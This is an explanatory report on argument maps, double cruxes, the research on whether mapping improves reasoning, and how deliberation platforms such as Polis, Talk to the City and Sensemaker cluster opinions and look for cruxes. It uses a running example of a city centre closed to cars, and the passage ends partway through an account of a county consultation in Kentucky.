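# Using groups of AI agents to map disagreements and find cruxes for human deliberation

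## What are argument maps and cruxes?

Groups of AI agents can help people prepare to deliberate on a contested question. An AI agent here is a language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text and then produces its own) with a role, some information and a turn in an exchange with other models or with people. Several agents argue over the question, list the claims on each side and pick out the few on which the disagreement depends. People then discuss the question using that material. The hope is that each agent can argue for a different side and look for faults in what the others put forward, whereas a single model might settle early on one line of thought.

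Such a group of AI agents is meant to produce argument maps and cruxes, and both ideas are older than language models. An argument map is a diagram of claims, with links showing which claims support or attack others. Richard Whately, an archbishop who wrote a logic textbook in 1826, advised students to draw an argument as a tree. A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The best-known procedure for finding cruxes in conversation comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

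### Drawing a map

Suppose a city council has to decide whether to close the city centre to private cars. This is the root question, which goes at the top of the map, and every claim in the map relates to it. Nothing can support or attack a question, so the first entry beneath it is the answer that the city should close its centre.

People in favour say that the air will be cleaner, and that claim gets a support link to the closure. Shopkeepers reply that shops will lose customers, which gets an attack link to the closure but not to the claim about air, because a shopkeeper can agree that the air will be cleaner and still object.

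Then someone reports that shops in similar cities kept theirs. This belongs one level below the arguments for and against the closure, with an attack link to the claim about shops, because it weakens an objection without giving anyone a reason to close anything. It is easy to mistake for a point in favour of the closure because the people who bring it up are usually in favour.

The fourth claim is that health matters more than drivers' convenience. On its own it has no bearing on the closure, because it is silent about what the closure would do. It starts to work once it stands next to the claim about air: one of the pair predicts an effect, and the other explains why the effect is worth the trouble. Argument mappers call two such claims dependent premises and give them a single shared arrow, whereas independent premises, each able to support the conclusion alone, get an arrow each. The finished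 map looks like this:

- Root question: Should the city close its centre to private cars?
  - Answer: The city should close its centre to private cars.
    - Support: The air will be cleaner, *and* health matters more than drivers' convenience.
    - Attack: Shops will lose customers.
      - Attack: Shops in similar cities kept theirs.

Even at this size, two of the four placements took some judgement.

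### What different formats record

Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel developed issue-based information systems (IBIS) in the 1970s for "wicked problems", which have little structure and no fixed list of solutions. An IBIS map has questions, positions that answer them, and arguments for or against the positions. The council's question would have at least two positions under it, closing the centre and leaving it open, with the cleaner air and the lost customers as arguments. The format suits a group that is still working out its options, because the group can add a position or question at any time. However, the map has no place to record why an argument bears on a position.

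The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made that slot the middle of his scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Toulmin thought that formal logic, with its premises and conclusions, was a poor model of how people argue in courts or in science, and divided an argument into six elements. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through them with Toulmin's own example, a man called Harry who may or may not be a British subject. The car closure fits the same frame:

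| Element | What it supplies | Harry | The car closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assertion to justify | Harry is a British subject | The city should close its centre |
| Datum | What the speaker has to go on | Harry was born in Bermuda | The air will be cleaner |
| Warrant | The general rule that leads from datum to claim | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Health matters more than drivers' convenience |
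| Qualifier | The strength of the step | Presumably | Presumably |
| Backing | Why the warrant holds | Statutes on nationality | Nothing so far |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances that would set the warrant aside | Harry's parents were aliens | Shops will lose customers |

The trade figures from similar cities have no row in the table, but Toulmin described the role such evidence plays. In his example, Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that Harry is British. The fact that Harry's parents were not aliens does not itself create the presumption, but tends to confirm it by ruling out one possible exception. The trade figures likewise support the case for the closure by ruling out a possible exception, which explains their position on the map.

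Verheij reports that backing differs from field to field: a system of classification backs the rule that whales are mammals, while a statute backs the rule about Bermudans. It is much less obvious what would back a ranking of health above convenience, and the cell for that backing is empty.

Neither IBIS nor Toulmin's scheme provides a way to calculate which claims survive once everyone has spoken. The usual starting point for that is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted a precise account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which argument attacks which, leaving out the content of the arguments. The rest of the theory follows from a few more definitions.

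- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member or itself.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set if, whenever something attacks the argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if every one of its members is acceptable with respect to it. Such a set can answer every attack from its own resources.
- The *grounded extension* is what the most cautious reasoner would accept. Write F(S) for all the arguments acceptable with respect to a set S. Start with the empty set, apply F, apply F to the result, and carry on until nothing changes. (On a finite map the process always stops.)

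The car example needs three arguments. Let *c* be the case for closing the centre, which includes the points about cleaner air and the priority of health. Let *s* be the claim that shops will lose customers, and *e* the evidence from similar cities. Then *s* attacks *c*, and *e* attacks *s*.

Starting from the empty set, the only acceptable argument is *e*, which nothing attacks, so F(∅) = {*e*}. Then *c* becomes acceptable because *e* attacks its only attacker, *s*, so F({*e*}) = {*e*, *c*}. Applying F again adds nothing, because *e* attacks *s* and no accepted argument attacks *e*. The grounded extension is therefore {*e*, *c*}, which includes the evidence and the case for closure but excludes the claim about lost customers.

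Without *e*, nothing attacks *s*, so *s* stands and *c* falls. In this field's terms, the evidence from other cities has *reinstated* the closure, even though it is not itself a reason for it.

Suppose instead that the shopkeepers reply that their knowledge of their own customers outweighs figures from elsewhere. Then *s* and *e* attack each other and every argument has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the cautious reasoner accepts nothing. Dung also defines less cautious answers, called preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that cannot be enlarged and remain admissible. Here there are two, {*e*, *c*} and {*s*}. Each is a coherent view, and the framework offers no way to choose between them.

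An argument "stands" if it has an answer to every attack that someone has written down. This doesn't make it true, and objections that nobody raised don't count. The calculation also ignores support. If the benefit to the air turned out to be tiny, *c* would still stand until someone entered that as an attack. A retrospective published 25 years later under the same main title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, lists later extensions that add support links, weights, probabilities and preferences between arguments. Some systems of AI agents build on these formats, and they leave out whatever their chosen format leaves out.

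### Cruxes and double cruxes

A map shows how claims bear on one another, but not which claims a person's opinion depends on. Two people can agree on every box and arrow and still base their opinions on different claims.

The idea of a crux fills that gap. *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017), the original CFAR text, describes two people who disagree about a statement A and look for a second statement B that is a double crux, meaning a crux for both of them. B qualifies if they disagree about it too, if learning that B was false would be enough to make the person who believes A give it up, and if learning that B was true would be enough to make the other person stop rejecting A.

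Suppose a resident believes that the city should close its centre (A) and that shops will keep their customers (B), while a shopkeeper believes neither. B is a double crux if the resident would drop the plan on learning that shops would suffer, and the shopkeeper would back it on learning that they wouldn't. The two still disagree about the closure, but they now agree that the city should close the centre if shops will keep their customers and leave it open if they won't. Sabien counts this as success even before anyone has looked up a figure, because they now have a shared question about the world.

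CFAR's procedure for getting there has five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, say 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete, by defining terms and choosing specific test cases, and by talking about actions where possible.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes alone and then compare lists, or the two can work together, saying aloud what it would take to change their minds.
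4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines B settled one way and then the other, and watches for a lingering reluctance to move on A.
5. Repeat, with B in the place of A, until there is something to research or test.

Step 3 can be very short. In *The Basic Double Crux Pattern*, a draft by the CFAR instructor Eli Tyre, a character named Alex agrees that people shouldn't drink tea if it causes cancer, and the facilitator announces a double crux. Tyre adds that real conversations often go less smoothly.

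The claim people argue about most may not be a crux for any of them. Suppose the resident and the shopkeeper spend an hour on whether the air will be cleaner, debating wind patterns, bus engines and where to put the monitors. The shopkeeper is worried about trade and would oppose the closure even if the air became spotless, while the resident would want a centre without cars even if the air stayed as it is. Settling the claim about air would therefore change neither person's position, though it would have the thickest cluster of boxes on a map. Sabien describes sitting through ten minutes of proof on a side point that could never have changed one's mind. People can also waste an opponent's time this way deliberately. The CFAR handbook's version of Sabien's *Double Crux* describes an arguer who hides the true crux among eleven supporting points so that the opponent gets worn out on the others.

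Double cruxes are probably uncommon. In the comments under the handbook chapter, someone answering from CFAR's teaching experience guessed that a belief has one dominant crux perhaps a third of the time. A reader calculated that both parties would then have one in roughly a tenth of all cases, and that the two cruxes would also match in perhaps a twentieth of all cases. The CFAR side agreed that about 5% sounded right. These figures are impressions from workshops, and Sabien acknowledges that the technique has not been formally studied. One worry in the same thread, which the CFAR side called plausible, is that a learner keen to please an instructor will invent a crux on the spot.

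Shared cruxes are scarce because people often have several independent reasons for a conclusion, each sufficient on its own, so refuting one doesn't change the conclusion. A claim is a crux for someone only if their conclusion depends on it, and a shared crux requires both parties' conclusions to depend on the same claim.

Under the strict definition, giving up B means giving up A, so nobody can consistently be more confident of A than of B. People can use this rule to check their own cruxes. Suppose the resident is 90% sure that the city should close its centre but only 60% sure that shops will keep their customers. If the claim about shops is a crux, the resident must think that closing the centre would be wrong in the other 40% of cases, and so can be at most 60% confident in the closure. Either the 90% is too high, or the claim about shops is an important consideration but not a crux.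 Many claims that people call cruxes would probably fail this test. Bensinger, Raemon and gjm use a softer definition, on which changing one's mind about the crux changes one's mind "a lot" about the belief. This makes being a crux a matter of degree, which later researchers have tried to measure.

### Facts, values and words

Finding the crux does not guarantee that anyone can resolve it. That depends on what kind of disagreement it is.

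The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they want things they cannot both have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* (2011) gives Stevenson's example of a union and a company arguing over wages. They differ on how much the cost of living has risen and what the company could afford. They also differ on whether they want wages to go up, and they might still differ on this even if they agreed on all the figures.

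The car dispute is mixed in the same way. Whether the air will be cleaner and whether shops will lose customers are questions of fact. They concern the future, so evidence from similar cities can inform the answers but not quite settle them, and a trial closure would provide more direct evidence. Whether health matters more than drivers' convenience is a question of value. According to a textbook summary of Stevenson from Oxford University Press, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, which may help with disagreements in attitude, but people who agree perfectly on the facts can still be in conflict.

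Some philosophers reject Stevenson's view that value disputes are clashes of attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* also describes a rival view, on which two people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. Both views have much the same implication for someone reading a map, since air monitors and shop surveys can't measure how much health is worth. But learning facts can change people's values. Stevenson's view allows for employees turning against their chief executive when they learn what the job pays, and a driver who saw the hospital admissions might come to care less about parking.

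In other disputes, the parties agree about the world and differ only over what a word means. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with a story by William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the parties distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to disagree about.

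Chalmers's test for less obvious cases is to forbid the disputed word and see whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. In the invented city, the word might be "close", and each side would instead have to say which vehicles may enter and at what hours. If the shopkeeper was picturing a ban on delivery vans that nobody had proposed, the objection disappears. If the shopkeeper still expects customers to stay away because they cannot drive in, the dispute was about trade. The test has a known limitation with very basic words such as "good", because people may be unable to state a real moral disagreement without them. Some disputes over words also matter a great deal in practice. For example, whether a taxi counts as a "private car" could determine whether its driver is fined.

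CFAR's second step, defining terms, catches many of the verbal disputes before the search for cruxes begins. CFAR also prefers cruxes that somebody could research, which directs people towards facts. It is still useful to find that a crux is a value. If the resident and the shopkeeper agree about the air and the shops, and disagree only about how to weigh health against convenience, the council can stop paying for studies of other cities. The two sides' remaining options are to persuade each other, bargain, or vote.

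## Do maps drawn by people help people reason?

Researchers have tested argument maps mainly on university students, using maps that the students or their teachers drew. A map might help a student remember more of a text, understand its argument better, or reason better afterwards about unrelated material, and each of these benefits needs its own evidence.

### Remembering a text and understanding it

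*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three experiments that randomly assigned first-year students to study methods. In the first two, students knew they would be tested and spent 10 or 15 minutes reading the same argument as either prose or a map. In the third, everyone read the prose, then either summarised it on a blank page or copied 12 missing claims into a ready-made outline or map. The memory test listed claims from the text, each followed by "because" or "but", and students had to supply the reason or objection.

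| Experiment | Task and time of test | Mean recall without a map | Mean recall with a map | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (131 students) | Read 30 claims in a lecture hall, immediate test | 5.8 | 8.0 | 28 |
| 1 | Read 30 claims alone in a booth, immediate test | 4.3 | 6.2 | 28 |
| 2 (286 students) | Read 30 claims, immediate test | 7.8 | 10.8 | 24 |
| 2 | Read 30 claims, test a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 | 24 |
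| 2 | Read 50 claims, immediate test | 5.3 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 2 | Read 50 claims, test a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 | 24 |
| 3 (136 students) | Work on a 30-claim text, immediate test | Summary 4.8, outline 7.8 | 9.4 | 24 |

Map readers remembered more straight away, on two topics. A week later their advantage was no longer statistically significant, and for the larger map it was almost gone. Many students missed the second test, including 36 of the 77 who had read the larger map.

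In the third experiment, the map and the outline both worked better than the summary but did not differ significantly from each other. An outline has a map's hierarchy but not its boxes and arrows, so Dwyer and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy matters most. The test may also have favoured maps a little, since "because" and "but" are typical labels for a map's arrows.

Only the first experiment tested understanding. Students judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the conclusion that computers can think, so guessing would score about 6. Students who had read prose averaged just over 7 and those who had read maps about 6.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both averages were so close to guessing that the test could hardly have detected a benefit from maps, so it doesn't show that maps fail to help.

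The result is still awkward for advocates of mapping, since a map is supposed to make it obvious which side a claim is on. One possible explanation is that each link relates a claim only to the one above it. In the car example, the trade figures have an attack link but help the case for closure, and a reader has to follow the chain upwards to see that.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence on understanding, from several years of a first-year Princeton seminar in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. For one unit, the seminar students and students in a large philosophy lecture course read the same texts and wrote essays on the same topics. A grader who did not know who had written the essays scored 15 from the seminar and 44 from the lecture course. The seminar students averaged 7.5 for understanding,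 against 5.8 for the lecture students. Overall, their essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, and 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. However, the seminar students had also learned in groups of 15, with far more personal attention.

### Reasoning about new material

The boldest claims for mapping come from the University of Melbourne, where the philosopher Tim van Gelder developed a 12-week course around software called Reason!Able. Students practised turning short passages into maps and checked them against model maps. The course applied the psychologist Anders Ericsson's idea of deliberate practice, that expertise comes from a lot of graded exercise with feedback.

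*Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* (Twardy) describes how the maps made feedback quicker to give. Students' most common mistake was to draw dependent premises as separate reasons. One remedy was the Rabbit Rule: "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." Suppose a student concludes that Socrates is mortal because he is human. The reason doesn't mention mortality, so the student has left out the premise that all humans are mortal. A marker could write "RR" beside the box, and the student could usually work out what was missing.

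van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, tested 232 students at the start and end of the course. They used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose 34 multiple-choice questions look quite unlike the mapping exercises. The average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4, a gain of 0.80 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the distribution to the 79th percentile. The study had no control group. From other research, van Gelder and colleagues estimated that students would have gained about 0.3 anyway, and they credited the remaining 0.5 to the practice.

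Twardy suspected that the Melbourne results depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm for the method. To find out, Twardy took over the lectures in 2002 as an inexperienced outsider. The class gained about 0.72, even though Twardy considered the first half of the course badly taught. This is some evidence against that suspicion, but it isn't an independent replication, because the same class makes up half of the 2004 study.

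A decade later, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies of courses based on mapping, many of them unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 courses that used maps most intensively. Van Gelder took 0.11 as the normal gain from a semester at university and attributed the remaining gain of about 0.6 to the courses. The 2004 study had put the normal gain at 0.3, which would leave only about 0.4. Because the studies had no control groups, the estimated benefit depends heavily on which figure is used for the normal gain.

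The Princeton study had a control group, which Cullen and colleagues recruited mainly from students who had applied for the seminar but could not get a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. On average, the 105 seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time and the 56 control students 0.5 more, a difference of 2.1 questions, or 0.71 standard deviations. The control students had started 1.5 questions ahead, and students with low initial scores tended to improve more. Adjusting for initial scores reduces the difference to 1.5 questions.

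Cullen and colleagues also criticise the test that Melbourne used, because its two versions share some identical or barely altered questions. In studies where students took both that test and LSAT questions, their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. The Melbourne figures may therefore overstate how much students' general reasoning improved.

### Is it the map or the practice?

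Weak study designs probably don't account for all of the gains measured in mapping courses. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports results from a large meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching. The average effect was 0.39 in studies that tested a single group before and after, 0.33 in those with a control group but no random assignment, and 0.30 in randomised experiments. If mapping courses follow the same pattern, better-designed studies would still find gains, but smaller ones.

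It is much harder to tell which part of a course produced the gain. The Princeton students spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets, received individual feedback on them, and had three instructors helping each class of 15. The control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments without maps. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the rest of the course.

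Monash University taught one critical-thinking course in several ways between 2004 and 2006. Students who did mapping exercises with automated feedback gained 0.45 standard deviations. Those who used Reason!Able in tutorials without automated feedback gained 0.22, hardly more than the 0.19 from the ordinary course. Students who used no maps but debated multiple-choice questions with their neighbours during lectures gained 0.40. Each version had only 40 to 65 students and ran in a different semester, so the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that feedback and active work matter more than the diagrams.

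In a blog post, van Gelder attributed the disappointing replications to other teachers keeping the maps but dropping most of the practice. The method was always "lots of argument mapping practice", and the maps were meant to make each hour of practice more useful. The hours partly fit this explanation. Monash students spent five to seven hours on the automated exercises, while the software at Melbourne recorded about ten. Within the Melbourne classes, the correlation between recorded hours and gains was 0.31, so practice time accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in gains between students. Some of that may reflect motivation, since keen students could both practise more and improve more.

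Van Gelder may be right about the replications, but he concedes in his reply that maps do little without practice. His reply also doesn't settle whether an hour with maps helps more than an hour of equally careful work on prose. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011) came closest to testing this in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*. They allocated 81 students to mapping, outlining or a control group for eight weeks. The mapping group then scored higher than the control group on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group scored higher than the control group on analysis and inductive reasoning. The two trained groups did not differ significantly, but with about 27 students in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

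The same researchers later gave some of 74 students an online course based on mapping and the rest no instruction. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (2012) reports that the students who took the course improved more, both overall and in analysing arguments. Many decent courses would probably also produce larger gains than no instruction.

In 2015 van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial of mapping. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of argument visualization in higher education, suggests that the evidence has grown since then but has not become much stronger. Of the 45 studies reviewed, 34 were quasi-experiments, which lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The outcome measures ranged from standardised tests to course grades, which makes the results hard to combine. *Charting the field* still calls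 for large randomised trials. A demanding course built around maps seems likely to improve reasoning, but how much the maps contribute is unknown.

### Deliberating on a shared map

Most of these students were mapping arguments that somebody else had written. When a group deliberates, its members also have to come up with the arguments. Mark Klein's Deliberatorium is an online platform where participants build one shared map of issues, proposed solutions, and arguments for and against them. Each point is meant to appear once, in its proper place, instead of being repeated throughout a long thread.

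*Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Klein, Spada and Calabretta) describes a trial in which over 400 members of the Italian Democratic Party discussed electoral reform. The trial compared the Deliberatorium with an ordinary web forum. *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) analyses usability, activity and the quality of collaboration in the trial. The forum produced more activity and more ideas.

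This does not show which group deliberated better. Some of the extra activity may have been repetition, which the map was meant to prevent, but the map's format may also have discouraged people from contributing. None of these measures shows whether participants understood electoral law better afterwards.

The map also needed a lot of maintenance. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the project had ten moderators and relied on donated time instead of funding. Forum moderators mostly deal with abuse and off-topic posts, but on a map someone also has to split posts that make several points, merge duplicates and move misplaced claims. This takes skill. Even with regular teaching, the Melbourne students were still confusing dependent premises with separate reasons well into the semester.

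Kialo, a public debating website, uses a similar structure. Users add pros and cons beneath a thesis, then further pros and cons beneath those, and the people running a debate can review suggested claims. Many people have contributed to Kialo debates, so the format is usable outside a classroom. But Kialo's popularity isn't evidence that it helps people reason better, and someone still has to keep each tree organized.

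### Building a map and reading one

People who build a map have to decide what the claims are, which depend on each other and what each bears on, while people who read a finished map are given those decisions. The best results, on the LSAT questions and the Princeton essays, came from students who had built maps for a semester. Students who read finished maps remembered more for a short while but showed no gain in understanding.

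That comparison is unfair to reading, because the readers had only 10 or 15 minutes with a map after a single introductory lecture. None of these studies compared people who built a map with people who spent the same time reading it. In Dwyer and colleagues' third experiment, students did something between building and reading a map by placing 12 claims in a structure someone else had designed. The experiment found a benefit for memory but did not test understanding.

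If a machine draws the map, people no longer build it themselves. The machine might also do much of the sorting and merging that occupied ten moderators in the Italian trial. But the people who receive the map are then in much the same position as Dwyer's readers. To decide one question, they don't need to become better reasoners in general, but they do need to understand the arguments about it, and there is little evidence that reading a finished map helps people do this. One simple option would be to leave part of the map unfinished and ask participants to place the remaining claims before the discussion. The third experiment gives some reason to try this, although an outline with gaps might work just as well.

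## How do deliberation platforms map the opinions of many people?

The Deliberatorium asked participants to put every point in its proper place, and ten moderators had to correct their mistakes. Other platforms only ask people to vote on short statements or answer a question in their own words, and software then works out the structure. This makes it practical to involve thousands of people. The result is usually a map of opinions, which shows who agrees with whom but lacks the support and attack links of an argument map.

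### From votes to opinion groups

The best known of these platforms is Polis, open-source software from 2012. It gained attention after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement used it, and the vTaiwan consultation process later used it in deciding how to regulate Uber. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) collected data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 in detail. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements. The largest, run by the German political movement Aufstehen, had over 33,000 participants.

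The organisers start a conversation by writing statements, typically about 23. Each has to make sense alone and fit into 140 characters. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to statements, but they can submit their own, which others then vote on if the organisers allow it.

Polis stores the votes in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*.

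Each person's row of votes is a position in a space with one dimension per statement. To show these positions on a two-dimensional map, Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the rows differ most, then plots everyone along them. If people who want to close the city centre also tend to expect shops to keep their customers, the two votes are correlated, and a single axis can represent most of the variation in both.

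Polis then uses a method called k-means to group people who are close together on the plot. The software places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how Polis tries every number of groups from two to five. It picks a number using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Polis normally counts only people who have cast at least seven votes or voted on everything available to them.

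### Scoring what every group accepts

A statement can win a large majority while one group rejects it almost unanimously. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the score that Polis uses to guard against this. For each group, let A be the number of people who agreed with the statement and V the number who voted on it. The estimated chance that a member of the group agrees is (A + 1)/(V + 2), and the score is the product of these estimates:

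score = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × …

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when a group has not voted, and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme value. A pass counts towards V but not A, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose Polis has found two groups in the city that is considering the car closure, one with 98 people and one with 18, and that everybody has voted on three statements:

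| Statement | Agree in larger group (of 98) | Agree in smaller group (of 18) | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city should close its centre to private cars | 94 | 1 | 82% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| The city should try a closure before deciding | 74 | 14 | 76% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |
| Shops will lose customers | 19 | 17 | 31% | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 |

The closure has the highest overall agreement of the three, but its consensus score is the lowest because almost everyone in the smaller group opposes it. The trial has less overall support but a much higher consensus score.

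The same estimates help describe what distinguishes a group. Polis calls a statement representative of a group if its members are much more likely than everyone else to vote a particular way on it, according to the definition quoted in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025). In this example, people in the smaller group are 4.5 times as likely as the others to agree that shops will lose customers.

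The consensus score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose it had split the larger group into a group of 68, of whom 67 want a trial, and a group of 30 who mostly see a trial as a delaying tactic, of whom only 7 want one. The trial's score would then be 68/70 × 8/32 × 15/20, or 0.18, even though nobody changed a vote. Each extra group also multiplies the score by another number below one, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

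Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, avoids part of this problem. The organisers usually choose the groups beforehand, for example Israelis and Palestinians, and a statement's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The closure would score 6% and the trial 76%. Adding a group lowers the score only if that group likes the statement less than all the others do. However, the organisers have to know in advance which divisions matter, whereas Polis can find divisions nobody expected.

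### How much of the map comes from the software?

Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from the published votes, because Polis updates its map as votes come in and each update starts from the previous one. The final groups therefore depend partly on earlier versions of the map, which the published files do not include. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9.

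The new numbers aren't necessarily better. But journalists and researchers often present the number of groups as a finding about the public, when it depends partly on the software. About three quarters of the conversations reported two groups, the minimum Polis allows, so even participants who largely agree will normally be shown as two groups. Grossi adds that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

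The software also decides what people vote on. It picks the next statement at random, but gives some statements a better chance than others. Gelauff worked out the weights from the source code:

weight = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes the statement has received, and *a* and *p* are the shares of agree and pass votes, calculated with the same added 1 and 2 as before. E is the statement's distance from the middle of the plot, which is large for statements that separate the groups. The last factor favors new statements, falling from 9 for a statement with no votes to 3 after ten votes.

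A statement's weight rises with agreement but not with disagreement. If ten people all agree with one statement and ten all disagree with another, *a* is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. With E equal, the first statement gets 121 times the weight. A statement that everybody opposes may be just as useful to know about, but few people will get to vote on it. Every statement had the same chance of being shown before 2018, and again between March 2025 and July 2026 because of a bug.

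These choices matter because most people see only a small part of a large conversation. In conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available. Organisers rejected about 45% of all statements participants submitted, though the rate in a typical conversation was lower. Polis therefore still needs moderators, but accepting or rejecting a statement is much easier than finding its place in a tree.

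### Extracting claims from free text

Polis groups people without using the meaning of the statements. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, uses a language model to read what people wrote or said. According to the institute's page about it, *Talk to the City*, the tool extracts the main arguments and arranges similar ones into clusters and subclusters. Each claim links to the exact words it came from, so a reader can go from a topic to a claim and then the quotation.

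Talk to the City (T3C) reports normally put the most common claims first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for disagreement instead. For each subtopic, the model receives a description and a list of claims, each labelled with the speaker's name. The model is instructed to write a new, specific statement that "would best split the participants into two groups", one that would agree and one that would disagree, then list the names in each group and explain its reasoning.

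The prototype records 0.5 for a speaker who agrees with such a statement, 1 for one who disagrees and 0 for one whose view is unknown. These numbers are only labels, since disagreeing is not twice as much of anything. The prototype then compares the statements in pairs, and each speaker contributes to a pair's score as follows:

- 0 if the speaker agrees with both statements or disagrees with both;
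- 0.5 if the speaker's view of either one is unknown;
- 1 if the speaker agrees with one and disagrees with the other.

The scores form a "controversy matrix", in which the highest values are meant to show where opinions diverge most. But they can mislead when two statements contradict each other, such as "shops will lose customers" and "shops will keep their customers". Any consistent speaker accepts one and rejects the other, so the pair gets the maximum score even if all the speakers are on the same side. Silence also raises the score. Ten speakers who never mentioned either statement would add 5 points, the same as a group in which five speakers answered the two statements differently and five answered them the same way.

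The developers tried the prototype on up to ten essays about AI, and the model misread at least one. It recorded the researcher Katja Grace as disagreeing with a statement because Grace's essay described work on AI capabilities as helpful for learning about alignment, but Grace was listing other people's opinions to respond to them. The developers found the mistake by following the link back to the essay. Someone who saw only the table would have had no reason to suspect it.

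### Why a dividing claim is only a candidate crux

*Finding cruxes in T3C* describes crux claims as the statements that best divide people's views, for example by determining which side of a debate they end up on. Dividing people is different from determining which side they take, and the prompt requires only that a claim divide them.

Whether people believe the air will be cleaner could perfectly predict whether they support or oppose the car closure, even if that belief is nobody's reason for their position. The claim would then not be a crux for anyone, just as it was not one for the resident or the shopkeeper.

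Asking a model for the claim that divides people most sharply can also lead it to restate the conclusion they are debating. "The city should close its centre" splits the two sides better than any other claim, but it doesn't explain why they disagree. One of the prototype's statements, that people should pursue AI development aggressively despite the risks, comes close to restating the whole debate.

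A claim can be a crux even if people split unevenly on it. For instance, a small group might drop its opposition on learning that delivery vans could still come in. One prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model break two arguments into individual factual claims and treats the contradictions between them as "crux candidates", which is more careful than calling them cruxes. Someone still has to ask real people whether their conclusion would change if they changed their mind about a candidate.

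### Sensemaker and the Bowling Green plan

Sensemaker, a toolkit from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, combines votes on statements with a language model's analysis of the text. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes the 2025 version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro by default. The model identifies topics and subtopics, sorts the statements into them, and summarises up to five themes in each subtopic. The software selects the statements that show agreement or disagreement from the vote counts alone, ignoring any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarises the selected statements, with citations that readers can check. When Jigsaw repeated the process, about 90% of statements fell under the same topics.

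Sensemaker's first large public use was in Warren County, Kentucky, where leaders expect the population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. Between 14 February and 17 March 2025, the county used Polis to ask people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted from the next 25 years. According to the WKU Herald's *Startup Garden discusses AI's role in the future of Warren County*, 7,890 people voted on 3,940 ideas. They cast over a million votes, roughly 127 each, so the average participant voted on about 3% of the ideas. Sensemaker then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics.

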